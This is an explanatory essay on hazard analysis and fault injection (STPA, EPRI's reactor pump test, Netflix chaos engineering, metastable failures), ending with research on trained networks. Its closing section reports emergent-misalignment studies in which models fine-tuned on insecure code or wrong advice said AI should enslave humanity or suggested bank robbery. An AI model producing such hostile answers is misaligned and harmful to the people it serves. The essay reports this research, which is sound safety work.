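1. **Define the losses and hazards.** The loss is the destruction of the spacecraft. One hazard is that the lander is above the ground without enough thrust to land gently.
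2. **Draw the control structure.** The software sends commands to the engines, and the leg sensors and radar send feedback to the software.
3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analyst asks when giving it, or not giving it, would create a hazard.
4. **Find the reasons.** The analyst works out how a controller could come to behave in each of these unsafe ways.

The list from the first step is usually short. Engineers who explained STPA to a committee of the US nuclear regulator, in NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013), expected five to ten items at most. The third step uses four kinds of unsafe control action, which here apply to the command "shut off the engines":

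| Kind of unsafe control action | On the Mars Polar Lander | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give a command that is needed | The engines keep firing after touchdown | The lander may tip over |
| The controller gives a command that is unsafe in the circumstances | The software shuts off the engines high above the ground | The lander falls |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The software shuts off the engines at 40 metres | The lander falls |
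| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | Does not apply, because shutdown is a single command | None |

The categories overlap, but that does no harm if the analyst finds the hazard under either heading. An analyst who asks "What if the software shuts off the engines too early?" can see that the lander would crash, without knowing anything about the legs or listing combinations of failures.

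In the fourth step, the analyst asks why the software might do this. The software shuts off the engines when its process model records a landing, so the analyst looks for anything that could make it record one while the lander is still in the air. A sensor could break, electrical noise could produce a false signal, or the program could keep an old signal that it should have cleared. Engineers could then require the software to clear any stored signal just before it starts using the sensors.

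This makes the problem look easier than it was. The designers had already tried to prevent early shutdown by designing the software not to act on the leg sensors until the lander was close to the ground. An analyst whose diagram showed only that rule could have decided that the hazard was under control. To find the gap, someone had to ask what the software did with signals that arrived earlier.

Knowing that unfolding the legs could set off the sensors also helped. Some engineers on the project understood this, but the software requirements did not describe it, so the programmers did not allow for it. The accident was therefore unforeseen only in the sense that the knowledge did not reach the people who could have used it. STPA might have prompted the programmers to ask the right people. The case gives much less reason to think that STPA would reveal an interaction that nobody on a project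 knows about.

### A blind test on a reactor's emergency pump

A fairer test is to give analysts a system with a known fault without telling them what the fault is. EPRI, the power industry's research institute, did this in a study of six methods for analysing digital controls in nuclear plants. Its team described the results to the NRC's committee in September 2013.

The system was a pump that supplies water to a reactor in an emergency. Steam drives the pump through a turbine. During a routine test at one plant, the operators pressed the start button and the system turned itself off. They tried two or three times, with the same result. The cause was as follows:

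1. The valve that admits steam was closed but leaked, so the turbine was already turning at about 700 revolutions a minute. The operators had no display of its speed.
2. A second valve, called the governor valve, was wide open, because the turbine had not slowed down enough for the controls to reset it.
3. When the operators pressed the button, the steam valve began to open and the turbine sped up. The controls would recognise this as a real start only when the valve was 17% open.
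4. Until then, the controls treated any speed above 1,000 revolutions a minute as the result of a leak. A turbine starting from rest could not reach that speed in time, but this one did, so the controls closed the governor valve.

Apart from the leaking valve, everything worked as designed, but a feature meant to protect the turbine had disabled a pump meant to protect the reactor. The designers knew that valves leak, but had not realised how a leak would change the order of events.

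EPRI's Bruce Geddes gave two MIT researchers, John Thomas and Blandine Antoine, a block diagram of the system without telling them what had happened. Within three days they returned a list of things that could make the system misbehave. The list included the root cause the plant had identified, a late signal from the steam valve. The plant removed this interaction, rather than adding another layer of protection, by bypassing the switch that sent the signal so that an emergency command would take effect immediately.

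The blind test is good evidence for STPA because the researchers could not work backwards from the answer. Geddes thought neither FMEA nor a fault tree would have revealed the problem, but no second team tested this by applying those methods to the same diagram without knowing the cause. The value of the result also depends on how many possible causes the researchers listed, because a list of a thousand would be much less useful than a list of ten.

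One success is also weak evidence of how often the method works. If STPA found only half of such causes, it would still pass a single test half the time. To show with 95% confidence that it finds at least 90% of them, analysts would need to succeed in 29 blind tests in a row.

Older methods did well on another of EPRI's examples, a set of pumps that circulate cooling water. A technician replacing a failed communication module had dropped a screw, which short-circuited the board that this module shared with another. Half of the control system lost contact with the other half, two pumps stopped contributing, and the plant shut down. EPRI's engineers, some with 30 years of experience, did not think of a failure of the shared board in their FMEA. Their fault tree showed that losing both modules would shut down the plant. In a HAZOP led by an experienced facilitator from Rolls-Royce, the team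 then identified the shared board as a way to lose both. The test was not blind, though, because the team already knew about the event it was trying to find.

EPRI concluded that no single method was likely to be both complete enough and quick enough, and it recommended combining methods. For example, analysts could use a fault tree to find which pumps and valves matter most, then use STPA to study the software that controls them. *Risk Informed Design* (Gibson, 2022) shows that EPRI later built STPA into its guidance, and calls STPA "an efficient and proven method", based on several workshops and experiments and on its use in other industries. The NRC has also considered using STPA to simplify its own guidance on digital controls. This adoption shows that engineers find the method useful, but it doesn't measure how many hazards they miss.

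### Comparing the lists

Several other comparisons have favoured STPA. In one, on a Japanese cargo spacecraft, analysts using STPA found every cause in the existing fault trees and some others. In another, on a procedure for aircraft changing altitude over oceans, the analysts found 19 safety requirements missing from two official documents. But *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) points out that people who had helped to develop STPA carried out the earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA.

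Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA and FMEA on a car system that warns the driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. Sulaman had already analysed the system with STPA. Beer, who had not looked at those results, then applied FMEA to the same description. The two analyses took about the same time, and Sulaman listed 22 hazards with STPA while Beer listed 21 with FMEA.

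The paper reports that 13 hazards appeared on both lists, 9 only on the STPA list and 8 only on the FMEA list. These figures differ slightly from the paper's table of matching hazards. In the table, two of the STPA hazards each correspond to two FMEA entries, so only 11 of the 22 STPA hazards have a match. Either count gives 30 different hazards in total.

Only the STPA list included the car braking unnecessarily because of a false collision signal, while only FMEA's included a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking and an attacker impersonating one of the car's sensors. STPA's omission of the switch to manual braking is surprising, since the switch concerns who controls the car. FMEA also found about as many software hazards as STPA, although some of STPA's supporters had written that traditional methods could not find software errors.

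STPA better explained how the hazards could arise. The causes it identified were more detailed and more often included missing or delayed messages between parts. FMEA had the advantage of ranking the hazards, which STPA does not do. Beer scored each one from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, then multiplied the scores. The failure to switch to manual braking scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 out of a possible 125, putting it among the highest priorities.

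Because only one analyst used each method, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from the methods and how much from the analysts. Beer had 20 years of experience in industry, while Sulaman had five years in research. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* found STPA a better choice than functional hazard analysis, which starts from what a system is supposed to do. That comparison looked at the methods' procedures and the kinds of requirements they produce. A better procedure should find more of the real hazards, but this still needs to be checked.

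### How many hazards did both analysts miss?

Two overlapping lists can give a rough idea of how many items are missing from both. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them and release them, then count the marked fish in a second catch.

Counting matched entries as one, Beer found 19 hazards with FMEA, and Sulaman also found 11 of those with STPA. If the searches were independent, this suggests that Sulaman found about 11/19, or 58%, of all the hazards. Since he found 22, the total would be about 22 ÷ (11/19) = 38. The two analysts found 30 between them, so about eight would be missing from both lists. With the paper's published figures, the same calculation gives five or six missing hazards.

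The true number is probably higher. A hazard that is obvious to one analyst is often obvious to another, which makes the overlap larger and the estimated total smaller. Hazards that are hard for everyone to notice do not affect the calculation. For example, neither analyst identified any hazards caused by human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that this was because the system involves little human input, but a driver can intervene while the car is braking automatically.

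They propose that experienced analysts compile a fuller list of hazards as a benchmark. This would help, but the list would contain only hazards those experts had thought of. Accidents and near misses unknown to the analysts being tested, like the one in EPRI's blind test, make a better benchmark because they can include causes that nobody had thought of. Researchers could give several teams the same diagrams and amount of time, and count false alarms as well as correct answers.

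### Can the categories make an analysis complete?

Thomas told the NRC committee that the categories of unsafe control action were complete because they came from control theory and not just from experience. This is plausible for commands, since a controller either gives a command or does not, and any command it gives has a time and sometimes a duration. But even if the categories cover every unsafe command, an analyst may still fail to identify some of them.

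The table for the emergency pump shows how much judgement the analyst needs. One command was to open the governor valve further. Whether this is safe depends on whether there is an emergency, whether the controls have received the start signal, and the valve position, turbine speed and water flow. The first two conditions each have two possible values, and the other three each have three, such as too high, too low or about right. That makes 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 combinations for one way of giving one command.

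John Stetkar, a member of the committee, objected that STPA was "nothing more than a truth table". A person still has to decide whether each row is hazardous, and will lose interest long before the end of a very long table. Ten variables with three values each would produce 59,049 rows. Stetkar also thought experience could have prevented the problem with the pump. Designers of emergency diesel generators had learned 50 years earlier to bypass this kind of protection during a start.

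Thomas replied that the table is only half of the method, and that analysts can combine rows when a variable makes no difference. The table for the pump shrank to about seven rows. This answers the objection about boredom well. But combining rows is safe only if the analyst is right that the variable makes no difference, and in a hidden interaction it makes a difference that nobody expects.

Before the AWS outage, an analyst using STPA would have asked what would happen if one of the directory programs applied a plan too late. But AWS's designers had already considered late plans and judged them harmless, so they might have given the same wrong answer. STPA could have helped more before the Iberian blackout. If an analyst had asked whether it was safe to cut off customers while the voltage was too high, an engineer who understood the grid would probably have seen the danger.

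The results also depend on what the analyst draws. Oil flowed into the engine room of the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis without any controller commanding it, so a diagram of commands and feedback would not have shown the route. STPA's fourth step covers physical disturbances, but somebody has to think of them. Even experts leave things out of small examples. Stetkar noticed that EPRI's FMEA table for the cooling-water pumps, which covered only three main components, did not include a valve opening when it should stay shut. The team thought its fault tree had included this, but could not explain why the table did not.

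### Are some systems impossible to understand?

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel has argued that some systems are "intractable", meaning that people only partly know how they work and that the systems change before anyone can finish describing them. If he is right, a hazard analysis of such a system will be out of date before it is finished.

Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, replies that engineers could not build and operate cars or aircraft if nobody could understand how these machines work. She also argues that if the designers cannot understand a system, its operators have even less chance of reacting correctly when something unexpected happens. Hollnagel gives emergency management after a natural disaster as an example of an intractable system. Leveson answers that such work depends on supplies, communications and trained people arranged beforehand.

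Leveson's argument about operators is strong, and it also applies to the hope that good organisations will catch what the engineers missed. Her argument about design is less convincing. The engineers who designed the emergency pump knew how turbines, valves and software work, and knew that valves leak, but the pump still shut itself off. People can understand how a system is supposed to work without knowing all the ways its parts can affect one another. Leveson herself wrote in 2004 that engineers were trying to build systems "beyond our ability to intellectually manage".

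She does not claim that analysis can find every hazard. She writes that in 40 years she has never met an engineer who believed that people could foresee and prevent everything that might go wrong. Perrow could accept that too, but they differ over how much danger remains after a good analysis and redesign. The comparisons of methods so far are too small to settle the question.

Leveson's 2004 article suggests that the answer changes as a technology matures. In the first half of the nineteenth century, engineers built high-pressure steam engines before they understood what happened inside the boilers, which often exploded. Extra safety devices did not solve the problem. Accidents fell rapidly only after the middle of the century, when engineers understood how boilers produced steam and could introduce effective procedures. Leveson estimates that a technical discovery took about 30 years to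 reach the market in the early twentieth century and only two or three by 2004. This leaves engineers much less time to learn how a new technology can fail before people depend on it.

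## Can deliberate fault injection find the interactions before an accident does?

Engineers who have only two or three years to learn how a new technology can fail may learn faster by making it fail on purpose. They can provoke an interaction and watch what happens instead of deducing it from a diagram. The routine test of the emergency pump provoked one by accident, when the reactor did not need the water.

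In fault injection, engineers cause the faults themselves. *Error Propagation Analysis for Multithreaded Programs* (2023) reports that fault injection tools traditionally imitated hardware faults, such as the errors caused by a stray particle striking a chip, but increasingly imitate programming mistakes too. To see what a fault did, engineers can compare the result with a "golden run" of the same program without the fault. This is unreliable when a program does several things at once, because two healthy runs can differ. A service running on thousands of computers never does exactly the same thing twice, so its engineers need a statistical comparison.

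### Breaking Netflix on purpose

Netflix runs much of its software on computers rented from AWS. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes a Netflix program called Chaos Monkey, which shuts down randomly chosen virtual machines during working hours. Netflix used it to push engineers to design services that could survive the loss of a machine, and eventually all of them did so routinely. Netflix then moved on to larger faults, and about once a month an exercise called Chaos Kong simulates the loss of a whole AWS region.

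Hochstein (2018), in *What I have learned doing chaos at Netflix*, recalls that one of these tools, Latency Monkey, was too dangerous. A later tool could confine a fault to a single customer's account.

Chaos engineering, which grew out of this work, is fault injection run as a controlled experiment on a whole software system, often while the system serves real users. It relies on the system being predictable on a large scale. Nobody at Netflix could follow what every server is doing, but the number of streams that customers start each second rises and falls in much the same way every day. When that pattern changes, engineers can tell that something is wrong without having known what to look for.

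Basiri and colleagues recommend experimenting on the live service even when a company can build a full test copy, because simulated customers never behave exactly like real ones. Other practitioners may be more cautious. In *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of writing on the subject, fewer sources covered experiments on live systems than covered defining normal behaviour or forming a hypothesis.

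### One experiment, step by step

Netflix has a service that remembers where each customer stopped watching. Customers should be able to manage without these bookmarks. Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues (2019), in *Automating chaos experiments in production*, explain how the company's experiment platform would check this:

1. **Define normal behaviour.** The main measure is the number of streams that customers successfully start each second.
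2. **Predict that it will persist.** The engineers expect customers to keep watching without bookmarks, even if they have to find their place themselves.
3. **Choose two groups.** The platform randomly assigns 1% of active users to the experiment and another 1% to a control group. It gives each group its own small copy of the servers that call the bookmark service.
4. **Inject the fault.** For the experimental group, every call to the bookmark service returns an error. For the control group, the service works normally.
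5. **Compare the groups, and stop if harm appears.** The platform receives counts of successful and failed starts every second, and it ends the experiment early if the experimental group does much worse. Otherwise, it runs a fuller statistical analysis at the end.

The control group deals with the problem of the golden run. If a football match keeps people from watching films, both groups will start fewer streams, so the experimenters won't attribute the drop to the missing bookmarks.

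Netflix also limits the possible damage. Experiments run only on weekdays between 9 and 5, when engineers are at work, and together they can affect no more than 5% of the traffic in any region.

One experiment revealed an interaction between two of a program's settings: its fixed number of threads and its timeout, which is how long a thread waits before giving up on a call. Engineers added a delay of about 900 milliseconds to the replies from a service that the program called. Each thread can wait for only one call at a time, so with ten threads, Netflix's default, a program can make 500 calls a second if each takes 20 milliseconds, but only 11 if each takes 900. All the threads were soon waiting, so the program rejected further calls and gave customers a substitute response. The timeout was too long for such a small number of threads, though either setting might have been harmless with a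 different value of the other. The solution was to shorten the timeout.

### What the experiments miss

Netflix's software generates many experiments automatically but skips any it classifies as unsafe, such as failing a service that has no substitute. This protects customers, but some of the failures that would do the most harm go untested.

Passing a test also shows only that the system can cope with the fault the engineers injected. In one experiment, Netflix made a service return errors, and the rest of the system coped well. The company later had an incident in which none of that service's servers appeared in the internal directory that other programs use to find them. The experiment had not covered this kind of failure, which resembles the one at AWS when the addresses disappeared.

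Problems that affect few customers are also hard to see. Suppose each group starts 100,000 streams during an experiment, and the fault blocks every start on a brand of television that accounts for 0.1% of streams. The experimental group will lose 100 starts, but chance will typically make the two groups differ by about 450, so the comparison will probably not reveal the problem. Netflix could include more owners of that television, but Basiri and colleagues were reluctant to expose a larger share of them to possible harm.

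### Choosing among 20 million combinations

The bookmark experiment involves a single fault. A company with 500 services can make each of them fail in turn, but there are 124,750 pairs and about 20.7 million triples. If it ran one experiment every ten minutes, 40 hours a week, it would need ten years to test all the pairs and more than 1,600 years to test all the triples. Netflix engineers change the software or its settings hundreds of times a day, so the early results would be out of date long before the testing finished.

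Companies have usually chosen which faults to inject either at random or by asking experts. Random selection wastes most experiments on combinations that could not do any harm. Experts do better, but they are scarce and expensive, as Alvaro and Tymon point out in *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing*. Anyone can use Jepsen, a well-known method for injecting faults into databases, yet as far as Alvaro and Tymon knew, its inventor had found every bug reported from it.

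Alvaro, Rosen and Hellerstein proposed a more systematic way to choose which faults to inject in *Lineage-driven Fault Injection* (2015). Their software starts from a good result and works backwards through everything that contributed to it. A system survives faults because it has more than one way to reach a good result, so a combination of faults can do harm only if it blocks all of them.

Suppose a customer opens Netflix and sees a list of films. A record of the request shows that a front service obtained the list from a cache, which is a store of ready-made answers. Lineage-driven fault injection would then go roughly like this:

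- **What the software knows at first:** The list needs the front service and the cache, so losing either might stop it.
- **Experiment:** The software makes the cache fail for a few requests. The customers still see their films, and the new record shows that a list builder and a group service put the list together instead.
- **What the software knows now:** There are two ways to produce the list. To block both, it must stop the front service, or the cache and the list builder, or the cache and the group service.

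The four parts can fail in 15 possible combinations, but only these three need testing, because any other harmful combination contains one of them. These three are the minimal cut sets of a fault tree, which the software built from records of the running system. An experiment revealed the substitute for the cache, so no engineer had to remember it.

Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues (2016), in *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale*, used fault injection at Netflix to test the request that loads the application and its first list of films. This request involves dozens of services and hundreds of points where something could fail. Testing every combination would have taken about 2¹⁰⁰ experiments, or roughly 10³⁰. Their software needed just under 200 experiments to cover the possibilities it had identified, and it found 11 new critical failures that could stop customers from watching.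 Several of these required a combination of faults.

This is strong evidence that a search can succeed even when the number of combinations is huge. It also supports the earlier point that many dangerous combinations may share a few causes. But a search could cover the possibilities and still miss failures. The original laboratory version could certify that a program had no bugs in its handling of faults, but only for the inputs and length of run the engineers had chosen. At Netflix the evidence was rougher, because the records showed which services had taken part in a request but not exactly what each had contributed. An experiment counted as finding a bug only if more than 75% of the affected requests failed, so a combination that made half of them fail would not have counted.

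The method also finds only interactions that appear in the records. If two services share a power supply but never call each other, the records will not show the connection.

### Failures that depend on load

Once a substitute for the cache had served customers successfully, the software at Netflix never again tested the loss of that cache alone. That was reasonable, but the software had tested the substitute on only a small fraction of requests, and a substitute that can serve a few customers may not be able to serve everyone.

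Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, give an example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second, behind a cache that answers 90% of all requests. Suppose customers make 2,000 requests a second, so that 200 normally reach the database. The load on the database then depends on how many customers lose the cache:

| Share of customers without the cache | Requests reaching the database each second |
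|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| 1% | 218 |
| 5% | 290 |
| All | 2,000 |

An experiment limited to 5% of customers would pass, but if the whole cache failed, the database would receive almost seven times as many requests as it could handle.

Such an overload can sustain itself after its trigger has ended, as one did at AWS. Bronson and three colleagues named this type of failure "metastable" in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). AWS engineer Marc Brooker welcomed the paper but thought it exaggerated how new the idea was, since people in control engineering, health care and other fields already knew such problems well (Brooker, 2021).

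In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) simulate a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. If a customer's program gets no answer within five seconds, it sends the request again, up to five times. The queue holds up to 150 requests. For ten minutes, customers send 15 requests a second, then go back to 5.

The server does not recover in the remaining half hour of the simulation. A full queue of 150 requests takes 15 seconds to clear, so each program gives up and tries again long before the server reaches its request. The server spends its time answering requests that no program is still waiting for. If programs repeat each request five times, the 5 new requests a second can become 30, three times what the server can handle.

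When the researchers limited the queue to 35 requests, the server recovered. A queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds, so answers arrive before the programs time out. This result complicates Perrow's advice to loosen coupling by adding slack. A long queue is a form of slack, and an engineer might lengthen it to avoid turning customers away, but here the extra room made a temporary overload permanent.

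Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, argue that metastable failures arise when a system's corrective mechanisms interfere with one another. Resending lost requests and working through a backlog are each sensible, but together they can keep a system overloaded indefinitely. This can happen without a broken part or a coding error, which makes it one of the clearest examples of interactive complexity.

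Huang and colleagues studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, which they found by searching hundreds of public incident reports and adding a case from inside Twitter. Repeated requests sustained more than half of the publicly reported failures. At least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable. These figures come from incidents serious enough for companies to publish, so metastable failures probably make up a much smaller share of all failures.

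Fault injection can miss a metastable failure even when engineers choose the right fault. In the simulated server, a ten-minute surge did lasting harm, but a surge of a few seconds would not have. The outcome depends on how busy the system is, how large the fault is and how long it lasts, so engineers have to test many combinations. Stopping the experiment early is also a poor safeguard on a live service, because a metastable failure continues after the fault is removed and the engineer might not be able to end it.

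Isaacs and colleagues therefore begin with mathematical models. A rough model takes seconds to show which settings look dangerous, a detailed simulation of those settings takes minutes, and an imitation service on real machines takes hours. Engineers stress the real system only after these steps. Thousands of calculations with the rough model can narrow the search to a few dozen simulations. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) develops the mathematics for overloads caused by repeated requests. These models can still leave out something important. The imitation service produced 20% more repeated requests after the surge than the simulation had, and the team was still looking for the reason.

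Preventing the failure can be easier than finding what would set it off. Farahbakhsh and colleagues show that a server can escape the trap if it answers new requests before repeated ones. They also redesigned a system for a large gaming company and proved that it would recover from any disturbance of a specified kind, without first locating the fault. Like the bounds on the Game of Life, such a proof holds even for sequences of events nobody has imagined, provided the disturbance is of the specified kind.

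### Would these tests have caught the AWS outage?

The most obvious tests would have missed the race between the Enactors. If engineers had shut down one Enactor, the others would have carried on. If they had delayed one briefly, it would have installed a slightly old plan that another update soon replaced. To cause the failure, they would have had to pause an Enactor after it had checked its plan, wait until another had applied a much newer plan, and release the paused Enactor just before the clean-up.

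Testers would be unlikely to produce that timing by chance, but an engineer who suspected the problem could arrange it in a test copy. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* argues that it seemed easy enough to predict that one Enactor might get far ahead of the others. Alvaro and Tymon suspected that testers could find most fault-handling bugs by injecting only delays between components. Delays were the right kind of fault to inject here, but they would have exposed the problem only if somebody had made them extremely long.

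Fault injection had a better chance of revealing what happened next. Anyone could foresee that DynamoDB might become unavailable for a few hours, and an experiment could have imitated such an outage without reproducing the race that caused it. The experiment would have had to run long enough, because the system that manages AWS's servers lost contact with them gradually over more than two and a half hours. It collapsed only when it tried to reconnect to all of them. A ten-minute experiment on a small share of the servers would probably not have triggered the collapse.

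AWS already tested its systems at large scale before the outage, but it said only afterwards that it was adding tests of this recovery process. Those tests should catch the same problem if it returns.

### What a run without failures shows

If each trial of a system independently fails with probability p, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 1,000 and n is 3,000, this is about 5%. An engineer who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. In general, if n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

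Seeing no failures in 3,000 trials does not show that the system never fails. If it failed on average once in 10,000 trials, there would still be a 74% chance of this result.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of what the system will meet in use. Experiments that are good at finding failures usually aren't, because engineers choose them where they expect trouble. 200 such experiments without a failure may therefore be more reassuring than 200 ordinary days, but no simple formula converts them into a failure rate. Repeating one experiment 3,000 times doesn't solve this, because it shows only how reliably the system copes with that fault. Each change to the software also weakens the evidence from earlier trials.

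Measuring the reliability of a system that must almost never fail takes an impractical amount of testing. Butler and Finelli (1993) showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no standard statistical method avoids this problem. They found that too much testing was needed even to extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, an approach some engineers had hoped would work.

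They also considered having separate teams write two versions of a program. Showing that each version fails less than once in 32,000 hours would take about 95,000 hours of testing, or roughly a year on eleven computers. If the versions failed independently, they would fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. But independence is an assumption, and testing it to that standard would take as long as testing the whole system. As with the two cooling pumps, a small shared cause would account for most of the risk.

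Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993. They showed that if engineers know only that a system has run for 10,000 hours without failing, it has roughly an even chance of running for another 10,000 without failing. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are fairly modest.

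Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard. Showing that a program fails less than once in 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 hours of realistic operation, which ten computers can complete in about four months. This modest level of reliability may be enough if something simpler, such as a mechanical valve, will prevent a disaster when the program fails.

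### Experiments designed by language models

Language models could help with the shortage of experts. Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajri (2025), in *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering*, built ChaosEater, which carries out the whole process for software running on Kubernetes, a widely used program that manages applications across many machines. Language models define normal behaviour, plan and run the experiment, and change the system to remove any weakness it reveals. Earlier tools could run a planned experiment automatically, but people still had to plan it and make the repairs.

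Kikuta and colleagues tried ChaosEater on small and large systems, and both human engineers and language models judged its work sound. This shows that a model can produce reasonable experiments cheaply, but not how many weaknesses it overlooked. A better test would be to plant some interactions in a system, as EPRI's blind test used a known fault, and count how many the model found.

The instructions that ChaosEater gives its models may also make them less likely to find interactions. An earlier description, *ChaosEater* (2025), includes a prompt that tells the model to tie each measure of normal behaviour to a single component. Netflix instead measures what customers experience, because a fault in one place may cause damage elsewhere. One example also limits the experiment to a minute, which would be far too short to reveal the slow loss of contact at AWS. Engineers can easily change both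 instructions. More capable models may also suggest faults that no engineer would have thought of, but somebody still has to run the experiments, which can be just as dangerous when planning them takes less work.

### When the experiment could be the accident

Netflix can accept the risk of these experiments because one that goes wrong usually only stops some people from watching a film. The harm is greater for a company whose customers run essential services. Huang and colleagues note that a metastable failure at AWS in December 2021 disrupted airlines and payment systems for several hours, and an experiment that triggered the same failure would have done the same damage.

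An experiment on a reactor can be catastrophic. In April 1986, the operators at Chernobyl were testing whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps while it slowed down, and the reactor exploded. Operators also cannot expose only a small share of a reactor to a dangerous fault and compare it with a control group, as software engineers can with 1% of users.

Operators of such plants can inject faults into a simulator, or test one piece of real equipment at a time, as they did with the emergency pump. But a simulator omits connections that nobody knows about, and testing one piece misses most of its interactions with the rest of the plant. A film-streaming company can therefore search for hidden interactions far more thoroughly than a reactor operator can, even though missing one would do much less harm.

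## What unforeseen behaviour has been found in trained networks?

Engineers have drawings that show what each valve in a reactor plant is for, but nobody has such drawings for a trained network, a neural network whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written instructions. A large language model consists of billions of numbers called weights, which a training program adjusts little by little until the network is good at predicting the next word in a huge collection of text. Developers then train it further on smaller sets of examples (fine-tuning) and often reward it for good answers (reinforcement learning). They choose the network's layout, the data and the scoring, but nobody decides what any particular weight should do.

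FMEA starts from a list of parts and their functions. Reading every weight in a trained network does not provide such a list. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the insides of language models, has written that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Researchers have learned what these networks do mainly by running them, and some of the results surprised them.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

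Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They argued that nobody could predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. This claim is weaker than weak emergence because it rules out only one way of predicting. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and specialised coding as examples of emergent abilities.

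In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, and the model gets a mark only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
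|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A researcher who recorded only whole answers would see almost no progress while the model's accuracy on single digits rose from 50% to 70%, and then a sudden leap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simpler case, in which a score rises steadily with the logarithm of a model's size but jumps from 0 to 1 when it is graded as pass or fail. When Schaeffer and his co-authors replotted published results with smoother measures, most of the jumps disappeared. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they accepted that some discontinuities might be real.

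Later work suggests that some abrupt changes appear even when performance is measured on a continuous scale. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability that models gave to the right answer in multiple-choice exams, which can change smoothly. This probability began to improve only after the models' error in predicting text fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions* found that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same time in small models.

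*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) repeated the same training with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's chance elements. On an addition task, the results fell into two clusters, even on a continuous measure. Two runs with the same recipe can end up in different clusters, so the best possible forecast for such a task is a probability.

The metric dispute matters for safety because harm often depends on the whole answer, as with a program for breaking into a computer, which either works or doesn't. A forecaster who tracked single digits could predict the leap in the table, but such smooth measures don't help with an ability that nobody thought to test. A test can also miss an ability that is already there. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes research by Lu and colleagues that attributes many of these abilities partly to the examples in the prompt,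 so a tester who wrote a worse prompt might not see them.

Researchers found sudden jumps in ability as models grew by running benchmark tests, before the jumps had harmed anyone. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes how the BIG-Bench collection of tests rated tasks by how steadily performance rose with model size and how suddenly it broke through. These ratings are a sensible precaution, but they cover only the tasks in the collection.

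### Broad effects of narrow training

In a study reported in February 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o model on about 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. As they expected, the model wrote insecure code, doing so more than 80% of the time according to Nature Asia's press summary. But it also gave misaligned answers, meaning answers that were harmful or hostile to people, to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. For example, the fine-tuned model wrote that artificial intelligence should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues called this behaviour emergent misalignment and also found it in other models, including one from the Chinese company Alibaba.

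Experts do not seem to have foreseen that narrow harmful training would have broad effects. *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a blog post by Intelligibberish, reports that researchers asked AI safety experts about this in a pre-registered survey, and that the experts failed to predict the result. A blog post is thin evidence. The failed prediction shows that expert judgement would not have put this hazard on a list, though it doesn't show that nobody could have worked out the answer.

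Other kinds of bad data have the same effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, from law to car maintenance. When they asked the model trained on wrong car advice for quick ways to make money, its first three ideas were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice, which a human reviewer would be more likely to miss, produced slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice, perhaps because the scoring left out answers that read like satire.

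The size of the effect varies widely. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found misaligned answers in 27% to 35% of cases after fine-tuning on medical, financial or sports data. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and tested them before and after for eight kinds of bad behaviour. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result), Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.565 and Qwen3.8-27B averaged 0.001. There was no clear relation between a model's size and its score.

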